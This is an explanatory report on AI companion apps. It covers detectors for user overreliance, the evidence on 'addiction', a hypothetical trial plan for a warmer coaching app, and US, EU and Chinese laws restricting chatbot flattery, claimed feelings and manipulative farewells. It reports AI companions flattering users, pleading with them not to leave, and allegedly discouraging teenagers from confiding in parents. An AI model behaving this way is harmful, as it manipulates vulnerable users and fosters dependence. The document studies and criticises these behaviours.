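The other scores would look worse in a real product, because the researchers tested each detector on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour. For deference, such as letting the AI decide whether one is overreacting, a detector that catches 93% of cases, with 93% of its flags correct, would wrongly flag about 1.7% of the other messages in that test. In the actual histories, only about 0.7% of messages showed deference. Among 10,000 messages, the detector would catch 64 of 68 real cases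 and wrongly flag about 171 others, so only 27% of its flags would be correct. That share could be higher, since half of the other messages in the test were deliberately hard to classify.

That error rate is tolerable if a flag leads to a gentle question. When someone keeps asking a companion to judge their feelings, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the companion first ask what the person thinks. They argue that stronger interventions need stronger evidence and that detection alone should never justify a drastic one. They also warn that monitoring intimate conversations for safety can turn into surveillance, especially if a company keeps the results or uses them to increase engagement.

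Harm appeared in 12 of the 114 histories, often alongside overreliance. The two overlap partly because the coding scheme lists dependence on the AI as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm. The scheme also counts as harms some negative emotions that may have done people good. For example, one woman felt bad after realising, while talking to her chatbot, that she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests.

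The donated histories can't show much about change over time either. Half of the 63 people with usable timestamps had histories covering about two and a half hours or less. Whether these behaviours predict later harm is still unknown.

### The dispute over "addiction"

The December 2026 review of 12 studies found no proof of true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Dolan reports that it still describes the bonds people form as potentially meaningful to them, and places people's involvement on a wide spectrum. The review is useful for correcting headlines that describe every attached user as an addict.

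Neuroscience News describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they might be. Some said they couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit, and some reported damage to their work, studies or relationships. These are recognised components of behavioural addiction. But the researchers chose posts about addiction, so the study can't show how common the problem is, and nobody examined the writers.

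Addiction to companions may exist even though it hasn't been proven, because few studies could have detected it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* reviewed 37 studies, most of which were surveys that questioned people once. More than half of the studies used students. Some defined "dependence" as addiction, others as compulsive use or overreliance, and a few didn't define it at all. To show addiction, researchers would have to follow people long enough to see them lose control of their use, suffer for it and continue anyway.

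Heavy users can also be content. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) sorted companion users into groups and named one "fulfilled dependent users". This group scored as high on problematic use as a group of lonely, moderate users. A clinician might consider that score a sign of a problem even if the users might consider their use a hobby they love.

On present evidence, the average user probably isn't addicted to AI companions, though a few users may be. If a change in tone makes more people stay up until three in the morning or stop seeing friends, product teams have reason to reverse it, even if none of those people would meet a clinical definition of addiction.

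### Why trust is a poor target

Measuring users' trust is not an adequate substitute for testing whether a companion benefits them or makes them dependent. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it. Trust can also rise while reliability falls. Models trained to sound warmer made more factual errors, and people trusted a model more when it approved of their behaviour in a quarrel.

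*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tested this more directly, in a six-week study of a chatbot that coached people on physical activity. The empathetic version inspired more trust than the version without empathy, but its users found it slightly less helpful for relieving stress, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .089). Dropout may also have distorted the stress result. Of the 18 people who left, half had the unempathetic version and 17% had the empathetic one. If the least satisfied people left, the ratings from those who remained would make the unempathetic coach look better than it was.

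A better target is trust that matches the quality of the advice. Auditors can measure this by giving people a mix of good and bad suggestions in a practice exercise and comparing how often they accept each. In a hypothetical example, users of one coach accept 80% of its good suggestions and 30% of its bad ones, while users of a warmer coach accept 90% and 60%. Users trust the warmer coach more, but the gap between their acceptance rates for good and bad suggestions is 30 points instead of 50, so they are worse at noticing when it is wrong.

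### An audit plan for a coaching app

Suppose a company that makes a coaching app for job seekers wants to release a warmer version. The app, its results and its thresholds are hypothetical, but any figures credited to a study are real.

The team could start with simulated users, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon hope will let developers find risks before release. Simulating many sessions can reveal obvious faults, such as growing flattery. A trial with people has to follow, because simulated users can't show whether a person becomes lonely.

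The team randomly assigns consenting adults to the current version, the warmer version or worksheets that cover the same job-search exercises. The trial lasts 12 weeks, with surveys at the start and after 4, 8 and 12 weeks. The team pays people for answering surveys but not for opening the app, so that opening it remains a free choice. It keeps surveying people who stop using the app. It also asks everyone whether they use other chatbots, because some people with worksheets will ask ChatGPT for help.

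#### How many people

To compare the averages of two groups, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The formula gives the number of people needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a small benefit of 0.2 over the worksheets, the team needs 15.7 ÷ 0.04, or about 393 people per group.

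Checking for dependence takes more. Say that 10% of people on the current version show signs of it, and the company won't accept an increase of five percentage points. If the two versions are really equal, the number needed for an 80% chance of ruling out such an increase is:

people per group = 6.2 × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 446

The team rounds this up to 450. If 30% drop out, it must recruit about 643 people per group, or 1,929 in all. Dropout could be much higher. The OpenAI and MIT trial lost 61% of the 2,539 people it recruited, and at that rate the team would need to recruit about 1,165 per group.

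At least 175 of the 450 participants should be very lonely at the start, which is enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations among them. That subgroup is too small to settle the question of dependence, because even if the two versions had identical rates, the data could rule out only an increase of more than about five percentage points. People with recent suicidal thoughts should be able to take part too, with a clinician available. Their satisfaction can't measure how well the app handles a crisis, because Varadarajan and colleagues found that people with more severe problems were less keen on having an AI escalate a crisis.

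#### What to measure and when to stop

The team writes down its thresholds before the trial begins. For the first four rows of this table, the release goes ahead only if a one-sided 95% confidence limit rules out a worsening of the stated size compared with the current version.

| Measure | How the team collects it | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Score for a job application written without the app in week 12 | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
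| Loneliness | Eight-question UCLA scale, from 1 to 4 | 0.15 points higher |
| Contact with people | Six-question Lubben scale, from 0 to 5 | 0.18 points lower |
| Dependence | Share of people whose unprompted use rises while their benefit or contact with others falls | 5 percentage points higher |
| Judgment | Gap between accepting good and bad advice in a practice exercise | Halt if the gap shrinks by 10 points |
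| Overreliance | Trained reviewers read a sample of conversations for recurring deference, exclusivity or distress | Halt if the rate is 1.5 times as high |
| Crisis replies | Scripted tests and any real cases | Halt after any reply that encourages self-harm or discourages getting help |

The limits for loneliness and contact are each a fifth of the standard deviation among participants at the start of the OpenAI and MIT trial. The dependence measure counts people because an average may change very little. In that trial, emotional dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Trained reviewers are necessary because ordinary raters miss much of what matters in a warm reply.

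A clinician from outside the company should have the authority to pause the trial on the day of a serious incident. If no incidents occurred among 643 people, that would be only limited reassurance, because the true rate could still be about 0.5%, or nearly 5,000 in every million users. The company should therefore release the new version in stages and keep checking. A version that has to pass seven tests will sometimes fail one by chance, in which case the team can repeat the trial but shouldn't change the limit.

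Suppose users of the warmer version give it higher ratings, make the same progress and show no change in loneliness, but 15% show signs of dependence, compared with 10% on the current version. With 450 people in each group, the data can't rule out an increase of up to 8.6 points, so the team stops the release. The team could then remove the companion's claims to have feelings, keep the acknowledgments and run the trial again.

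## Meeting the legal limits on simulated warmth

In some places, the law will soon require companies to remove a companion's claims to have feelings. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B, which restricts how chatbots may express emotion, praise and closeness to people under 18. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Earlier state laws on companions mostly required notices and crisis plans, while this one regulates the wording of ordinary replies.

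### What New York restricts

The statute, published as the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features, six of which concern warmth. The last column gives illustrations, and no court has ruled on any of them.

| Subject | The statute's words | A line that would probably break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated emotion | Suggesting that the companion is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions" | "I've missed you." |
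| Claimed relationship | "a personal relationship, professional relationship, or an authority figure role with the user" | "As your coach, I'm on your side." |
| Opinions and appeals | "personal opinions or emotional appeals" | "Please stay a bit longer." |
| Flattery | "outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" | "Nobody writes a CV like you do." |
| Questions about feelings | "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" | "Are you lonely tonight?", to someone who asked about a deadline |
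| Memory | Using health or personal matters learned "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session" | "Did you ever ring your sister?", a week later |

The other six cover encouragement of self-harm or drug use, sexual content, secrecy and isolation, deception about being a machine, engagement that overrides safety guardrails, and any other ways of simulating companionship that the attorney general identifies by regulation.

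A companion that answered a goodbye with "You're leaving me all alone?" would most likely break the act's rule on emotional appeals, and probably the one on human emotions too, although the act doesn't use the word "guilt". The rule on opinions applies even when the user asks for one. If a 16-year-old asks which of two cover letters is better, the companion should compare the letters without saying "I love the second one."

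The act applies to any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes general assistants like ChatGPT as well as companion apps like Replika. It exempts systems for customer service and for research or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other topics. A coaching app that can discuss a rejection as well as a CV probably doesn't qualify for an exemption.

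The restrictions also affect adults, because a company may offer the restricted features only after checking that a user isn't a minor. It can accept a user's claim to be under 18, but not an unsupported claim to be an adult. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For a company that trains its model on intimate conversations, losing the model could be worse than the fine.

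### How the state laws compare

Before New York's new act, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. The lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson compared them on 1 September 2026 in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

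Most of these laws apply only to systems that seem human and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use a broader definition that covers any bot simulating human conversation. Every state except Hawaii exempts business tools or other narrow uses.

All twelve laws require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a way to escalate repeated or severe cases. All but Rhode Island's law and New York's older one add protections for minors, commonly including measures against emotional manipulation and against rewards for staying longer. Connecticut goes further and forbids offering minors a companion foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.

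The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, is an early law that demands little about tone. A company must disclose that its companion is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also maintain a crisis protocol and, every three hours, remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But the law doesn't forbid any manipulative tactic. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 draft, describes an earlier version that would have required reasonable steps against engagement strategies that manipulate users emotionally. Legislators removed that duty before the bill passed.

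The Washington State Legislature's HB 2225, *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026), does name such tactics. It lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques" that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent when they know a user is a minor or aim the product at minors. One is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, use the product less, or delete the account. That covers most of the pleading farewells described earlier, though perhaps not the promise of "one more thing", which doesn't simulate distress. Others include prompting the user to return for emotional support and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. The law also requires that all users be told the chatbot is an AI at the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors, and the crisis protocol it requires must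 cover eating disorders.

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family is suing OpenAI. The law requires reasonable measures to stop companions from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It also requires notifications and most memory to be off by default, and limits children to an hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings.

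The next table compares the four laws' rules on tone.

| | California SB 243 | Washington HB 2225 | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the rules on tone | None | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Whom they protect | Nobody | Known minors and users of products aimed at minors | Under-18s, or everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | Under-18s and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked |
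| Praise | No rule | "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" | Any "flattery or sycophancy" |
| Claimed feelings | No rule | Restricted when a user wants to leave or cut down, or when romantic | Restricted | Restricted |

These laws treat flattery in three different ways. Washington's test is what the praise was designed to do, which transcripts alone won't show. Under California's newer law, the test is whether the praise fits the occasion, which a reader can judge from the transcript. New York sets no threshold, so saying "Well done" to a teenager who has finished a first CV is lawful only if nobody considers it flattery.

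Read literally, SB 1119 also leaves California without a state requirement for break reminders for six months. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement duties don't start until 1 July 2027. A company would still be foolish to switch the reminders off during that gap.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act protects adults as well as children, but it requires much more proof. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Harm to mental health or finances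 can count, even if it builds up over time or the company didn't intend it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A farewell that keeps an adult talking for another 80 seconds would almost certainly fall short of significant harm. A stronger case would involve someone whose companion persuaded them over several months to drop their friends or spend their savings. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the companion's technique caused those decisions, and the studies of long-term use described earlier show how hard that is. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm and doesn't list loneliness as a vulnerability.

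China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like interactive services in December 2025. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social contact or foster addiction. It also required them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and to let them leave an emotional companion without obstruction. The exit rule addresses manipulative farewells more directly than anything in the EU's ban, and it applies whether or not the user is harmed. Because this was a draft for comment, a company launching in China should work from the current official text.

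### Complaints and lawsuits about emotional design

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, including the Young People's Alliance, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate Replika's maker. They alleged that it marketed the app deceptively and designed it to foster emotional dependence, partly through intimate messages early in the relationship. Their complaint doesn't establish that the company broke the law. In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse any company of breaking the law.

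Private lawsuits have gone further. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. According to Senator Padilla's office, which promoted SB 243, Garcia claimed that the company used addictive design features to lure him in. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the companion's emotional design was unlawful.

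In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT pushes teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities (Gioino, 2026, *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action*). OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children and would keep improving the model. The states are relying on general consumer protection law, which also applies in states that have no law on AI companions.

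### Objections and what legislators answer

Critics' most persistent complaint is that companies can't tell what the laws prohibit. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who says the New York law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The trade association CCIA (2026) objected similarly to an earlier draft, pointing out that a ban on encouraging people to isolate themselves could cover basic public health warnings. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) also criticises Washington's definitions as unclear.

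The final New York wording made the problem with flattery worse. The draft that CCIA criticised restricted outputs that put flattery or sycophancy ahead of the user's safety, but the enacted version drops the comparison with safety and restricts both. The attorney general can issue rules to clarify this, and a list of permitted and forbidden examples would help designers a great deal.

California's legislators tried harder to define the problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) argued that sycophancy can harm people who aren't especially vulnerable, citing Cheng and colleagues' study of how readily chatbots approve of users' actions. At that stage the bill defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement. The final law restricts only excessive praise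 and flattery, which is easier to apply but misses most of what the study measured. "She obviously enjoys watching you fail" endorses the job seeker's view of their sister without praising anyone, so California's rule probably wouldn't cover it. New York's vaguer word, "sycophancy", is more likely to cover it.

Age checks affect people the laws aren't meant to protect. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes checking every user, partly because it makes chatbot companies collect more personal information. Ambrose would instead have parents mark a device as a child's, so that apps could read the mark. New York's legislators tried to limit the intrusion by requiring companies to delete the data afterwards and to offer more than one method, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company.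 California relies first on an age bracket supplied by the device's operating system or app store, which is closer to Ambrose's proposal. Any check may still put off someone who uses a companion because they can't face telling anyone about their depression.

The most serious objection for designers is that users could lose useful support. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) describes a RAND study which found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. CCIA warned that New York's limits on emotion and personalisation would damage tutoring, creative writing and special education tools, and could push teenagers towards unregulated companions abroad. As a trade association, CCIA has an obvious interest in saying so, but the rule on memory supports part of its case. If a 15-year-old mentions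 suicidal thoughts on Monday, the act appears to stop the companion from using that information in a new session on Tuesday, even to respond more carefully. California's law exempts information needed for a child's safety from its limits on memory, and New York's should too.

The sponsors' main answer is that waiting does more harm than imprecise wording. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Assemblymember Alex Bores responds to opposition from technology and business groups by citing Adam Raine's death. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, quotes Hochul saying that minors will no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". This is a good argument for restricting claimed relationships and encouragement of self-harm, but a weaker one for restricting a companion's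 memory of a teenager's exam timetable.

*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported SB 1119, although trade groups had asked for changes to it.

### Two replies under the New York wording

Suppose the job seeker is 17, lives in New York and writes in January 2027, "I didn't get the job. I feel stupid for having hoped." One companion replies, "My heart sank when I read that. I've been rooting for you all week, and I think you're far too good for them. Are you lonely tonight?"

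Every sentence has a problem. A sinking heart suggests human emotion. "Rooting for you all week" implies a personal relationship and uses what the job seeker said in earlier sessions. "I think you're far too good for them" is a personal opinion, and it is flattery because the companion knows nothing about the other applicants. The last question goes "beyond a direct response to a user prompt" because the job seeker mentioned feeling stupid but said nothing about loneliness.

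Another companion gives the reply recommended earlier: "I'm sorry. You'd let yourself want this one, so it stings, and that can easily turn into feeling stupid. But hoping wasn't stupid, because you couldn't know the answer until they gave it."

This reply is probably lawful. It discusses the job seeker's feelings, but they raised the subject. It disagrees with them instead of flattering them, and its reason doesn't depend on the companion's opinion. The weakest point is "I'm sorry", which a strict reader could take as a claim to feel sorrow. "That's hard news to get" would be safer and almost as kind.

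The rule on memory causes more trouble when a new session starts. If the job seeker comes back to the app the next morning, the companion can help with the CV but shouldn't mention the sister unless the job seeker does. Similarly, a coaching app may not be able to say "You'd planned two applications this week", because a teenager's career plans are arguably personal matters from an earlier session. The cautious solution is to ask "What are you aiming for this week?" each time, which is tedious for someone who settled that with the app on Monday. In California a parent could turn the memory back on, but New York's act has no such exception.
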